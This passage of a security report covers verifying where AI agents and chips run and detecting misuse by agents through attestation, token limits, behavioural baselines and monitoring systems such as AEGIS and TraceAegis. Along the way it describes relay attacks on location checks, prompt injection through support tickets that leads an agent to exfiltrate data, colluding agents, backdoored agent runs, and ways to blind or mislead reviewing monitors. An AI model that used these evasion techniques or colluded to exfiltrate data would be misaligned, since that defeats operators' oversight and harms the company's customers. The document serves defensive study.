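The landmark measures the distance to whichever device computed the answer, and any device that holds the key can compute it. If someone copies a chip's private key to another chip, the second chip can answer in place of the first. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats key extraction as the main security issue.

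A relay can defeat the location test even if the key never leaves its hardware. Suppose a genuine server in Dublin answers the landmark within half a millisecond, but the harness runs in another country. The harness sends all its requests through the Dublin server, which adds the right credential and forwards them to the cluster. The server passes the location test because it is in Dublin, and the cluster logs a Dublin address. Some staff fake their location in much the same way, by keeping a company laptop connected at an approved address.

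The relay slows down the agent's requests, but too little to notice. A 5,000 km detour through fibre adds about 50 ms to a round trip, while a single call to the model can take several seconds.

The best available defence is to combine the location test with attestation. If the Dublin server can run only approved software that doesn't forward requests for other machines, a forger can't easily turn it into a relay. As in the defence against relayed quotes, the credential's private key should also stay in the same protected hardware as the key used to answer the landmark. An attacker abroad could still steer an agent running in Dublin by planting instructions in a support ticket.

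### The IETF draft on software and place

Krishnan and colleagues propose the Verifiable Proof of Environment Attestation Profile (V-PEA), which combines evidence of what a machine runs with evidence of where it is. Earlier versions were named the Verifiable Geofencing Attestation Profile (V-GAP). A geofence is a geographic boundary that software enforces. The evidence comes from a machine called the location anchor host, which contains a TPM, a program that handles workload identities, and a source of location data such as a satellite receiver.

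Suppose the company owned the Dublin machine and connected it to a satellite receiver. SPIRE's node program would handle the identities, and the exchange would go as follows.

1. **Request.** The SPIRE server creates a nonce and passes it to a separate verifier, which sends it to the machine.
2. **Where.** The node program reads the latitude, longitude and margin of error from the receiver, and hashes them. It computes another hash from the TPM's public key and the receiver's serial number, which links the two devices.
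3. **What.** The machine measures the node program's file. The TPM's registers already hold the measurements from start-up.
4. **Seal.** The node program combines the location hashes, its own file's hash, the TPM's public key, the nonce, the time and the privacy setting. The TPM signs a hash of all this together with its register values.
5. **Check.** The verifier recomputes the hash and checks the signature. It compares the software measurements with approved values, rejects evidence that is too old, and tests whether the position lies inside the permitted boundary.
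6. **Credential.** If everything passes, the SPIRE server issues or renews a certificate. It can add the result in a field marked "critical", so that any program that doesn't understand the field has to reject the certificate.

The main contribution is the single signature in step 4, which covers both the software quote and the position, so changing either one invalidates it. With separate signatures, a forger could combine a fresh software quote from a machine in Singapore with an old position from Dublin.

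A TPM's signature doesn't prove that a position is correct, because the TPM will sign whatever data it receives, including a false position that a receiver calculated from fake signals. Krishnan and colleagues therefore tell implementers not to rely on the TPM alone as evidence of correct location.

For rented machines, the design adds less than the abstract suggests. The draft expects a cloud machine's location to come typically from the provider's own statement of its zone or region, so the company gets a well-protected copy of the provider's claim. The public reference implementation can also fall back on a configuration file if it has no mobile or satellite reading, and the TPM then seals whatever location an administrator entered.

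Installing a receiver on every server would be expensive, so Krishnan and colleagues suggest in their draft that a few anchor hosts could serve a whole cluster. The other machines would then have to show that they are near an anchor, perhaps by precise timing. The researchers leave that protocol to later work and warn that such methods are vulnerable to relay attacks. They also don't specify how to map a position to a legal jurisdiction, or who would maintain the map of boundaries and on what authority.

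**The privacy option** uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The machine can prove that its coordinates lie inside an approved area without disclosing them. A mistake in the program that encodes the area's boundary produces proofs that verify but are wrong, so the draft requires an independent audit. Krishnan and colleagues consider the option unnecessary for servers in known data centres and recommend plain coordinates there. It is more useful for phones and laptops, whose exact position can identify a person.

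### How the draft changed

Krishnan's June 2025 version gave SPIRE's node program a plug-in that read the machine's location sensors. A "geolocation manager" outside the machine combined these readings with data from mobile operators. It also checked periodically, for instance every five minutes, whether someone had removed a sensor or swapped a SIM card. Krishnan considered this workable only where the company owns and manages the hardware. By October, the draft had become Smith, Lopez and colleagues' *Zero-Trust Sovereign AI* (2025), but its abstract described much the same framework.

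The V-GAP version of 1 March 2026 was more formal. *Privacy Preserving Verifiable Geofencing with Residency Proofs for Sovereign Workloads* (Krishnan, Smith and colleagues, 2026) specified the sealed bundle and the zero-knowledge option, and divided the evidence into three layers. The first ties a workload to the node program, the second covers the machine's software, and the third covers the machine's location. The draft defined only the second and third. It then moved from the IETF's workload identity group to its remote attestation group, and its intended status changed from informational to standards track. The V-PEA name appeared in May.

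V-GAP called a mobile operator's signed position an "endorsement". V-PEA sensibly corrects this by treating it as one more piece of evidence that the machine collects, because the operator vouches only for the position, and its signature doesn't show that the machine is genuine.

The AI-agent use case became narrower over the same period. In the June 2025 version, a secure agent obtained proof of its own location before downloading sensitive data. In the March 2026 version, the evidence came from the node program on the agent's machine. The June 2026 version describes an "AI agent platform" that issues credentials for sensitive operations only if its machine passes both checks. The narrower claim is easier to defend because the evidence covers the node program's file, not the harness or the model. Linking an individual workload to the node program is still left to another draft.

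V-PEA is far from being a standard. In August 2026, the draft by Krishnan and colleagues was still an individual submission, meaning no IETF working group had adopted it, although they had asked for adoption. The current version expires on 15 December 2026 unless they renew it. The reference implementation includes automated tests of the whole exchange, but the draft reports no trials against attackers.

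### Locating AI chips

Governments are putting more effort into locating AI chips than into locating agents, because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and smugglers evade the restrictions. Many advanced chips already contain a unique key that they can use to answer a landmark. Avellar and Grunewald report that a simple version of the delay test has worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. They rate the method as highly effective, by which they mean that it makes evasion more expensive, not impossible. The method can't locate a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because the chip has to be running and connected.

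Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the chip software would cost less than $1 million, and that the landmarks would cost another $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates less than $1 million over several years for set-up and maintenance, with several dozen landmarks. Both rely on the same report by Brass and Aarne, so the estimates are not independent. Either amount is small compared with what chipmakers earn.

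Nvidia's software for this purpose is called Fleet Intelligence. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), an open-source program on each server collects readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest chip generations, the software also provides cryptographic evidence that the hardware is genuine. It was optional at first, and Jacobs noted in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to install it. The software also can't switch a chip off.

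In early November 2026, Nvidia made location verification a condition for new cloud partners in South-East Asia, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026). On 30 November, it extended the requirement to "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that rent out computing power on its chips. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, and Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement takes effect, which chips it covers or what happens to companies that refuse. TecnoAndroid adds that Nvidia hasn't explained how it will verify location during audits. Exame cites a December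 2025 Reuters report on Nvidia technology that estimated a chip's country from signal delay, but it's unclear how much the audits will rely on that.

The US Congress may soon require something similar. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). By November, the Senate had put it into its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Congressional leaders cleared it for the final text in early December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the bill.

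Accounts differ on what the Act would require. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that chipmakers would have to track advanced chips and report suspected diversion. Avellar and Grunewald quote a version that calls for "mechanisms that implement location verification" but names no technique. ZDNet Korea reported that the bill didn't make tracking technology compulsory. Eastland describes the December version as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism".

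Keeping an inventory gives much weaker evidence of a chip's location than measuring delay. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, US prosecutors allege that smugglers shipped servers to China, then showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. A replica might satisfy an inspector who reads the sticker, but it couldn't respond correctly to a landmark without the chip's key.

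Even a perfect chip register wouldn't locate the infrastructure agent. A chip has its own key and usually stays in the same rack for years, but successive requests to a model can go to different chips in different countries. The register could show that all of these chips are where they should be, but not which of them computed the answer to the engineer's request. The harness and its commands run on ordinary processors, which these rules don't cover.

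A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it. TecnoAndroid notes that a company can rent computing power abroad without importing any components. Separate US rules on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, address this.

### Which location each method establishes

No single method locates the infrastructure agent's model host, execution host and network address.

| Method | What it establishes for the infrastructure agent |
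|---|---|
| IP geolocation | The probable place of the network address |
| Region label or field | The provider's claim about the execution host or model host, depending on who supplies it |
| Signed instance document | The cloud provider's claim about the execution host |
| TPM key and site inventory | The execution host, if the inventory is right |
| Satellite or mobile position | The execution host, if it has a receiver and the signals are genuine |
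| Signal delay | A maximum distance to the key, and so to the execution host if the key is there |
| V-PEA | The execution host, as reliably as its source of location data |
| Chip location | Where a chip is that might have served the model |

The company's evidence is strongest for the execution host. It can ask for a signed instance document and a fresh TPM quote from the Dublin machine, and it can rent a second server nearby as a landmark for measuring network delay. If the second server is with a different provider, one dishonest provider can't falsify both the document and the delay. This would probably satisfy most auditors, though a careful forger could still run a relay.

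The model host is much harder to locate. Timing the model's response doesn't help, because a one-second response could come from up to 150,000 km away. A ping to the provider's network address is faster, but the machine that answers may only be a gateway forwarding requests to another country. Unless the model host has a key it can use to answer a landmark, the company has to rely on its contract and the geography that the provider reports with each response. If a residency rule requires stronger evidence, the most dependable choice is to run an openly available model on machines in a building that the company or its auditor can visit.

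## Do working hours mean anything for an agent?

Suppose the cluster's audit log shows a change to the checkout service at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. If the engineer in Munich made it under her own login, a security analyst would probably call her to check. If the infrastructure agent made it, the analyst can infer little from the hour alone.

Login times are useful evidence about staff because people sleep, take leave and can't be in two places at once. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Why AI Is Becoming the Enterprise's Most Dangerous Insider* (2026), Marshall Heilman, head of the insider-risk monitoring vendor DTEX, lists access at unfamiliar hours among the changes in behaviour that often come before an incident. Outside attackers also favour quiet hours. Sophos (2026), a security company, examined 661 incidents and found that attackers launched 88% of ransomware payloads, the programs that lock a victim's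 files, outside business hours.

The 88% figure should be compared with 76%, the share of attacks that would fall outside a 40-hour working week if they came at random times (128 of 168 hours). An off-hours alert is useful only if legitimate activity is rare at those times. Dividing 88% by the share of legitimate activity that happens off-hours gives the factor by which an off-hours action raises the odds of an attack.

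| Whose account | Legitimate activity outside business hours | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 5% (assumed) | About 18 |
| Software developer | 36% | About 2.4 |
| Agent that works evenly around the clock | 76% | About 1.2 |

The developers' share comes from *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026), which found that 35.8% of ordinary commits (saved code changes) and 37.2% of commits with AI-involved code fell outside working hours. The factors are rough because the AI-involved commits came from people using AI tools, not agents working alone, and the two sources may define working hours differently. But even if every attack happened outside business hours, the factor for the round-the-clock agent would be only 1.3.

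The infrastructure agent is somewhere in between, because it mostly acts when an engineer asks. A change at 3 a.m. is unusual for the engineer, so the analyst should check whether she requested it. Sharad's *The Insider Threat That Doesn’t Sleep* warns that judging agents by human standards risks a flood of false alarms, while treating them as ordinary automation risks missing real anomalies. Microsoft lists six ways its identity service can flag an AI agent as risky, and none uses the hour of day or travel. The closest is a spike in sign-ins.

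### One identity in Frankfurt and Virginia

Impossible-travel rules combine time with place. Elastic's *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in* (2026) looks for successful sign-ins by one user within 90 minutes, from places at least 500 km apart, at an implied speed of at least 800 km/h. Suppose one copy of the infrastructure agent signs in from Frankfurt at 10:00 and another signs in from Virginia a minute later, under the same identity:

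```
speed = 6,500 km / 60 s
      = 108 km/s
      = 390,000 km/h
```

This is almost 500 times the threshold. It would suggest a stolen password or a VPN if the user were a person, but it is normal for two replicas.

The rule's details also make it erratic for an identity with many copies. It counts the time between sign-ins in whole minutes and computes no speed when the count is zero, so two sign-ins 20 seconds apart don't trigger it. It also skips any user who appears in more than five regions. Both choices are reasonable for travelling staff.

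Elastic avoids many false alarms by excluding non-interactive sign-ins, such as background token renewals, because these often come from cloud regions unrelated to the user. That would also exclude much of an agent's activity, as well as sign-ins by a thief who renews a copied token. Elastic also advises analysts to treat interactive sign-ins from hosting companies as highly suspicious, but an agent on a rented machine always connects from a hosting company.

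A more useful rule compares each sign-in with the places where the company has started a copy. Sign-ins from Frankfurt and Virginia would then be fine, but a third from Singapore would raise an alert. If every copy has its own identity, the rule that nobody can be in two places at once becomes useful again, because `infra-07` should run on only one machine at a time. The list of places has to be current. detection.fyi's *Entra ID Service Principal with Unusual Source ASN*, a rule for programs that sign in from unfamiliar networks, lists new deployments, disaster-recovery sites and changing IP addresses as causes of false alarms.

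### What can replace office hours

An agent's work usually has a cause, a limit and a person responsible for it. A company can record these and check each action against them.

| Control | What the company records | What raises an alert | How ordinary work triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected schedule or trigger | Planned start times and the event behind each run | A run with no matching time or event | Retries, a backlog after an outage, time-zone changes |
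| Link to an open task | Task number, status and the systems it concerns | An action with no open task, or on an unrelated system | Someone closes the task early, or an emergency repair starts before anyone opens one |
| Just-in-time window | Who approved access, and its start and end | A request outside the window | A queue delays the start, or the work overruns |
| Short token lifetime | Issue, expiry and each renewal | Use of an expired token, or renewal after the task ends | A retry with an old token, or clocks that disagree |
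| Session limit | Start, latest action and end | A run longer than the limit | A long task, or a wait for approval |
| Limit on copies | The identity and machine of each running copy | Too many copies, or two with one identity | Extra copies for a backlog, or an overlap during an update |
| Responsible person available | The agent's owner and the duty rota | A risky action when nobody on duty can intervene | Time zones, unrecorded shift swaps, tasks that outlast a shift |

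Schedules are the easiest to get wrong. A job that clears old files at 02:30 Munich time has two possible start times on the last Sunday in October, when the clocks go back and 02:30 occurs twice. Recording times in UTC, which has no summer time, removes this confusion, but a backlog of jobs will still start at unplanned times after a two-hour outage. Recording the event that started each run handles delays better, since a late job can still refer to the original event. However, an outsider who can submit support tickets can use them to create events.

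An open task is similarly weak evidence if the system checks only that one exists, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction usually still has a valid task number. The check should compare the action with the task, so that a ticket about the number of checkout copies can't justify reading the customer database.

**Just-in-time access** means granting access for one task and withdrawing it when the task or a time limit ends. For change CHG-4812, an access service could give the agent the scaling role from 10:00 to 10:30. Kubernetes checks permissions on each new request, so removing the role at 10:30 blocks the next request even if the agent's token is still valid. With four such windows a day, the agent would hold the role for two hours instead of 24. Michael Scott of Immuta argues for this approach in an interview with Help Net Security, saying that an agent shouldn't keep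 broad access just because it might need it again. Just-in-time access doesn't prevent misuse during the window, and a command shell that the agent opened at 10:29 may stay open after the window ends.

To set a session limit, a company needs to know how long normal runs last. Anthropic measured this for Claude Code, its programming agent. The median turn, a stretch of work without human input, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. If a company had the January distribution and 10,000 turns a day, a 45-minute limit would produce more than ten alerts a day from ordinary work. According to The Decoder, the increase was steady across model releases, so a limit that suited the agent last winter is probably too low by now. These figures don't test whether a limit catches misuse. Elastic lists likely false alarms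 for its rule but gives no measured false alarm rate.

If an agent has a fixed limit of 40 copies and only five are running at night, an intruder could add 35 unnoticed. The company could detect the first extra copy by comparing the copies in use with those its own software started, provided that each copy has its own identity.

Office hours still matter for the last control in the table. The agent can delete a database at any hour, but at 3 a.m. there may be nobody to stop it. The company could allow routine scaling at any time and hold irreversible actions until the owner or a deputy is on duty. This rule could delay an emergency repair, so somebody needs the authority to override it.

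### Fifteen minutes against ninety days

Suppose a thief copies a bearer token as soon as the login service issues it. If the token is valid for 15 minutes, the thief has 15 minutes to use it. If it is valid for 90 days, the thief has

```
90 × 24 × 60    = 129,600 minutes
129,600 / 15    = 8,640 times as long
```

A token stolen at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is 7.5 minutes for a 15-minute token and 45 days for a 90-day token. If the token leaks into a log file and a thief finds it a day later, the 15-minute token has already expired, but the 90-day token could work for up to 89 more days.

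The possible damage doesn't shrink by a factor of 8,640. At one request per second, a thief can send 900 requests in 15 minutes, and setting the checkout service to zero takes only one. An alert may also come too late to help. Microsoft computes all its agent detections after the sign-in and warns that such results can take up to 48 hours to appear. A 15-minute token would have expired almost two days before that. Short lifetimes are useful because they limit a theft that nobody has noticed.

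Automatic renewal can cancel this benefit. Tasks often outlast their tokens, so the harness must get new ones. In OAuth, it can use a refresh token, a second credential that usually lasts much longer. A thief who copies a 90-day refresh token can use it to obtain one 15-minute token after another, 8,640 in all, so the exposure is 90 days again. If each renewal also extends the refresh token, the exposure may have no end date. An intruder who controls the Dublin machine may not need to copy anything, because SPIRE's node program there keeps renewing the agent's identity.

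Renewal should therefore depend on something that a thief lacks or that ends with the task. The login service could require a signature from a key inside the machine's TPM, check that CHG-4812 is still open, and refuse renewals after a fixed total time. It can also accept each refresh token only once. If a token arrives twice, somebody may have copied it, so the service cancels all the tokens descended from it. But a harness that retries after a lost response also sends the same token twice, and forty copies sharing one refresh token would soon lock one another out.

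Microsoft issues 24-hour tokens to some workload identities, but participating Microsoft services keep checking whether the identity is still allowed in, so an administrator can block it before the token expires. This avoids frequent renewals, but a thief keeps access until a person or an automated detection system flags the identity, whereas a 15-minute token that can't be renewed expires whether or not anyone notices the theft.

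### Clocks and trusted timestamps

All of these limits depend on clocks. If a 15-minute token expires at 10:15 and the cluster's clock is five minutes slow, the cluster accepts the token until 10:20, a third longer than intended. If the clock is fast, the cluster refuses valid tokens. Many systems prevent such refusals by allowing a small tolerance, which also lengthens every token's life. A five-minute error hardly matters over 90 days, but shorter lifetimes need more accurate clocks. An agent that can change the cluster's time settings could extend its own access, so its role should not include that permission. The machines should also authenticate their time server.

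Accurate clocks don't stop someone from writing a false time into a record. Suppose the harness changes the checkout service at 10:02 without approval, then creates an approval record dated 10:00. The internet standard RFC 3161 defines a way to detect this. Whoever records the approval sends its hash to a time-stamping authority, an independent service that signs the hash together with the current time. The backdated record couldn't get a timestamp earlier than 10:02, as a genuine approval would have.

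The timestamp proves that the record existed by the stated time, as long as the authority's clock and signing key are sound. It doesn't prove who gave the approval. To save requests, the company can timestamp the root of a Merkle tree that covers many log entries. But if it does this only every ten minutes, the timestamp can't settle a dispute over a two-minute difference. Approvals of privileged changes probably deserve their own timestamps, and the cluster should check them before it makes the change.

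### Access that outlives the person who approved it

Companies had trouble ending access on time long before they had agents. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 cases of insider sabotage in critical infrastructure sectors between 1996 and 2002. Most of the saboteurs were former employees. Only 43% had authorised access at the time, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2005), and most used compromised, shared or secretly created accounts. Dawn Cappelli told the outlet that some organisations forgot to disable a departing employee's access, while others tried but overlooked one way in.

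Agents add more ways for access to continue after someone leaves. Suppose the Munich engineer leaves and the company disables her login. Tokens the login service has already issued may work until they expire, and refresh tokens may work until somebody revokes them. She may also have given an application permission to act for her, and Elastic warns that such grants survive a password reset. If the infrastructure agent created a service account or a scheduled job during one of its access windows, that remains too.

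ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access. How partners can stop over-privileged automation* describes how a team gives an agent an existing key for a trial, the trial becomes a production service, and the key stays active. An agent can also inherit its creator's permissions and keep running after that person changes jobs. The article, written by an executive at the identity-management company JumpCloud, recommends giving every agent a named owner and an expiry date. In JumpCloud's survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and the US, only 21% of organisations had controls to govern their non-human identities.

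When an owner leaves, the company has to stop each of her agents, transfer it to someone else or ask a new owner to authorise it again. If the company suspects her of misconduct, stopping everything at once is safest, but this could stop jobs the shop needs. In an ordinary departure, it could let running tasks finish within their existing time limits and refuse renewals until a new owner approves them. The company also has to find whatever the agents created, which is much easier if the log links every new account, key and scheduled job to the task that produced it.

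## How is unusual access by an agent detected?

A certificate identifies the infrastructure agent and a role limits what it may do, but as Sharad points out, neither shows whether anyone should have expected a particular action. Security teams look for unexpected actions with user and entity behaviour analytics, which compares an account's activity with its behavioural baseline, a statistical description of what it usually does. "Entity" covers machines and programs as well as people, so an agent can have a baseline too. Sharad, writing for Splunk, which sells such software, argues that existing methods also work for agents and that the main difficulty is getting enough data about the agent. The experiments below suggest that the baseline is also a serious difficulty.

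### From log entries to an alert

Suppose the company has joined log entries for 1,999 past sessions of the infrastructure agent. A simple analytics system could use them as follows.

1. Choose features. An analyst decides which numbers will describe each session, such as how many services the agent touched, how much data it received, how many new destinations it contacted and how often it changed privileges. The order of calls can become a number too, by counting pairs of consecutive calls that rarely occur together.
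2. Build the baseline. The system stores the values of these features for all past sessions.
3. Compare with peers. It also looks at what similar agents did on the same day. If every copy reads 30 services on the eve of a sale, one copy that does so is not suspicious.
4. Score the session. For each feature, the system counts the past sessions with a value at least as high. If there are `k` of them, the feature gets `log10( 2000 / (k+1) )` points.
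5. Alert. The system raises an alert if the total exceeds a threshold, for instance the total that only 1% of past sessions exceeded. Here, let this be 5 points.

In a routine session, the agent doubles the number of copies of the checkout service. In a hijacked session, it reads a support ticket containing an attacker's instruction, collects the settings and recent logs of 31 services, and sends them to an unfamiliar address. The cluster permits every call because the administrator had given the agent's role read access to all services.

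| Feature | Routine session | Points | Hijacked session | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services touched | 2 | 0.2 | 31 | 2.3 |
| Data received | 60 KB | 0.3 | 40 MB | 3.0 |
| New destinations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Privilege changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rare pairs of calls | 1 | 0.7 | 6 | 2.7 |
| Total | | 1.2 | | 10.0 |

For example, nine past sessions touched 31 or more services, which gives log10(2000/10) = 2.3 points. The features aren't independent, because an agent that reads more services also receives more data. A total of 10 therefore doesn't mean odds of about one in ten billion, as it would if they were independent, so the threshold should come from the totals of real past sessions.

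The choice of peers matters as much as the choice of features. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that compares groups of agents and highlights actions that are unusually common in one group, so that a person can look at those first without having to define misbehaviour in advance. But forty copies with the same model and instructions will tend to make the same mistake, and comparing them with each other would hide it. The company would learn more by comparing them with copies that run a different model.

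### Why an agent's baseline moves

Baselines of normal behaviour are hard to maintain even for human staff. According to *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), people's behaviour shifts, analysts who know the organisation have to retune the system, and a detector trained at one company rarely works at another. As a result, detectors raise far more false alarms than analysts can review.

An agent's behaviour also varies from one session to the next, because the model determines the steps. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic's agent that helps a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress. The agent may use the orthopaedics tool or the psychiatry tool first. Either order is fine, but a detector built from examples of only one would raise a false alarm at the other.

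A model update can change the behaviour of every copy on the same day. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) provides the best available measurement of this problem, using 1,198 agent runs on six models. In half of the runs, the agent had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain inputs trigger. Sanna described each run with 51 features and trained detectors on one model at a time. The detectors correctly classified 92.7% of runs from the model they were trained on but only 49.2% of runs from the others, which is no better than chance. Timing differed most between models, while the order of calls was more stable. A detector trained on several models and given the model's name as a feature was 90.6% accurate.

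These figures probably overstate how well detection works on a familiar model, because Sanna kept only malicious runs that differed noticeably from normal ones in at least two features. They may also overstate the effect of an ordinary update, since most of the models came from different companies. Even so, the company shouldn't assume that the old baseline still applies. It can run the new model on recorded tasks in a test environment, build a separate baseline, and switch over a few copies at a time. Relearning the baseline automatically every night would be easier, but an attacker could gradually widen it.

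Harmful acts that look routine are the hardest to detect. If the infrastructure agent sets the checkout service to 0 copies instead of 12, it touches the same two services with the same calls and scores the same 1.2 points. An analyst could add the number of copies as a feature, but only after thinking of this danger. Omissions are also hard to detect. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) notes that a skipped step barely changes the shape of a run, since the remaining text and tool use look ordinary.

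### Rules, tasks and reviewing models

A company can also judge an agent's actions without asking whether they are statistically unusual.

Fixed rules are the simplest alternative. The company can block or flag any call that creates an administrator account, deletes a database or scales a production service to zero. These rules need no record of past behavior and still work after a model update. *AgentSpy* (2026) mentions a design in which the agent declares rules for its own work, such as running the tests before saving a code change, and the operating system enforces them. As with the policy service described earlier, somebody has to anticipate the harmful actions. The rules can also block legitimate work, such as shutting down a service that the company has retired.

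Comparing an agent's actions with its assigned task can catch more. Change CHG-4812 concerns the number of checkout copies, so reading the logs of 31 services would be unusual even though the role permits it. The comparison is less precise when the task is vague, since almost any action could be part of "find out why the shop is slow". It also fails if the task comes from an attacker's support ticket.

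When a task is vaguely worded, a second model can read the agent's tool calls or transcript and judge whether they make sense together. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI used such a system on tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of which were deliberate tests, raised alerts of moderate severity, and no real conversation reached the highest level. OpenAI says the monitor flagged everything that employees reported separately, but its detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how much misbehaviour both the monitor and the employees missed. The monitor also reviewed actions only after they had happened, so it could not have prevented a deletion.

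Independent tests give more reason for caution. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* cites an experiment in which five models, each with five sets of instructions, tried to spot runs that falsely appeared successful. No combination scored above 0.65 on AUROC, the probability that the reviewer ranks a random bad run as more suspicious than a random good one, and guessing would score 0.5. Spotting an attack is a different task and may be easier, but an attacker can address planted text to the reviewer as well as to the agent, since both read it.

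Many methods also work too slowly to stop an agent. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares nine studies on detecting anomalies in agent runs. Only four of the methods can produce their main result while the agent is still working.

### AEGIS and the limits of an authorised job

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents a strict form of task comparison for scientific computing clusters, where many research groups share machines and storage. Its system, AEGIS, is meant to catch an agent that has valid credentials but follows an attacker's instructions. AEGIS produces signed evidence of the agent's actions and checks whether they fit its authorised job, whereas the attestation described earlier concerns the software a machine has loaded.

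Each job has a profile that specifies which files the agent may use, which addresses it may contact, which tools it may run, how much time and data it may use, and whether it may share data with other agents. A user can write the profile, start from a template, or have a language model infer it from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number in Slurm, the cluster's job scheduler, so that an attacker can't substitute a more permissive one.

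On each machine, a small program inside the Linux kernel records when the agent opens files, reads or writes data, connects to an address or starts another program. Once a second, AEGIS signs a bundle of this evidence and sends it to a central verifier, which compares it with the profile. The verifier also tracks file use across agents to detect when one agent writes data to a shared folder and another reads it. Depending on the severity of a violation, AEGIS slows the job down, withdraws its access to shared files, suspends it, or ends it and revokes its credentials.

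Li and colleagues staged four attacks, three times each, on one machine with 256 processor cores:

- instructions hidden in a shared data file
- instructions left in a temporary folder that other users' jobs could read
- a compromised tool
- two agents working together to smuggle data out

AEGIS detected the attack in all 12 trials. The median delay was half a second, because the researchers launched each attack midway through a one-second interval. By then, the agents had typically sent out 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack, which is little data but enough for a password or an access key.

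The researchers also compared AEGIS with simpler defences on recorded versions of the four attacks. A filter on outgoing data, an audit of file access and a strict sandbox each detected two, and behaviour analytics applied to each agent separately detected none. Li and colleagues built these alternatives themselves, so this result is weak evidence about commercial products, but it fits the checkout example, in which a harmful session looks statistically normal.

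The perfect detection rate deserves some scepticism. Switching off any one of four specialised checks let exactly one attack through, which suggests that the researchers designed the checks and the attacks with each other in mind. One of these checks, which looks for known patterns of malicious instructions, is off by default, and without it AEGIS detected three of the four attacks in the controlled test.

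AEGIS raised no false alarms on six normal workflows with 42 actions in total, but this sample is far too small to show that its false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 39% per workflow, all six would still pass without an alarm about one time in 20. The same calculation per action rules out only rates above about 7%, assuming the 42 actions are independent and typical. This uncertainty matters because AEGIS can end a job without human approval.

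The central verifier used about 0.04% of processor time. In stress tests that repeated a single operation, the kernel program made opening a file take 24% longer and reading one 28% longer. Ordinary jobs also do other things, and in a separate controlled study with a mixed workload, the overhead grew from 1.1% with ten agents to 4.0% with 500.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an action isn't a violation if the profile fails to forbid it. They also assume that the kernel, the scheduler and the program that collects the evidence are trustworthy. AEGIS also couldn't distinguish the infrastructure agent setting the checkout service to 12 copies from setting it to 0, because both involve the same system calls and an encrypted message to the same address. The shop would still need a check at the API server, which receives the actual number.

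### Learning what normal runs look like

Writing a profile for every job takes work, so other researchers have tried to learn the limits from past runs. Liu and colleagues' TraceAegis (unrelated to AEGIS) needs only the order of the tool calls and their inputs and outputs. A gateway between the agent and its tools can record these without access to the agent's prompts. TraceAegis works out which tools usually depend on which, and which can run in either order. It then splits each run into short sequences, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each sequence is normal. For instance, referring a patient to orthopaedics may be normal if the patient has knee or arm pain. TraceAegis flags a new run if the order is unfamiliar or the conditions don't hold.

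Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on two simulated agents, one for a clinic and one for company purchasing, using 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. With DeepSeek-V3 as the language model, TraceAegis found 96% of the abnormal clinic runs and 93% of the abnormal purchasing runs. The same model found only 78% and 76% without the learned conditions. A reviewing model therefore seems to catch considerably more abnormal runs when it has a description of normal work.

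The published precision and accuracy figures imply that the test used about 300 normal runs per agent, and that TraceAegis raised false alarms on about 3% of them for the clinic agent and 7% for the purchasing agent. In another test, on a technology company's own agent, it detected 132 of 140 runs whose sequence an internal attack team had tampered with. That figure covers only attacks, so it doesn't show how often the company's ordinary work would have triggered an alert.

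Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Skynet*, compare whole runs instead of short sequences. Their system turns a run into a graph whose points are steps and whose lines show how one step led to another or supplied it with data. Two neural networks convert the graph into a list of numbers `z`. One looks at what the steps were, and the other at how they were connected. The training data contains only normal runs and slightly damaged copies of them, for example with a step assigned to the wrong agent or a loop of retries that goes on too long. The system then sorts the normal runs into 150 groups with centres `c(1)` to `c(150)`, and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest centre:

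```
score = smallest value of ‖ z − c(k) ‖²  over all k
```

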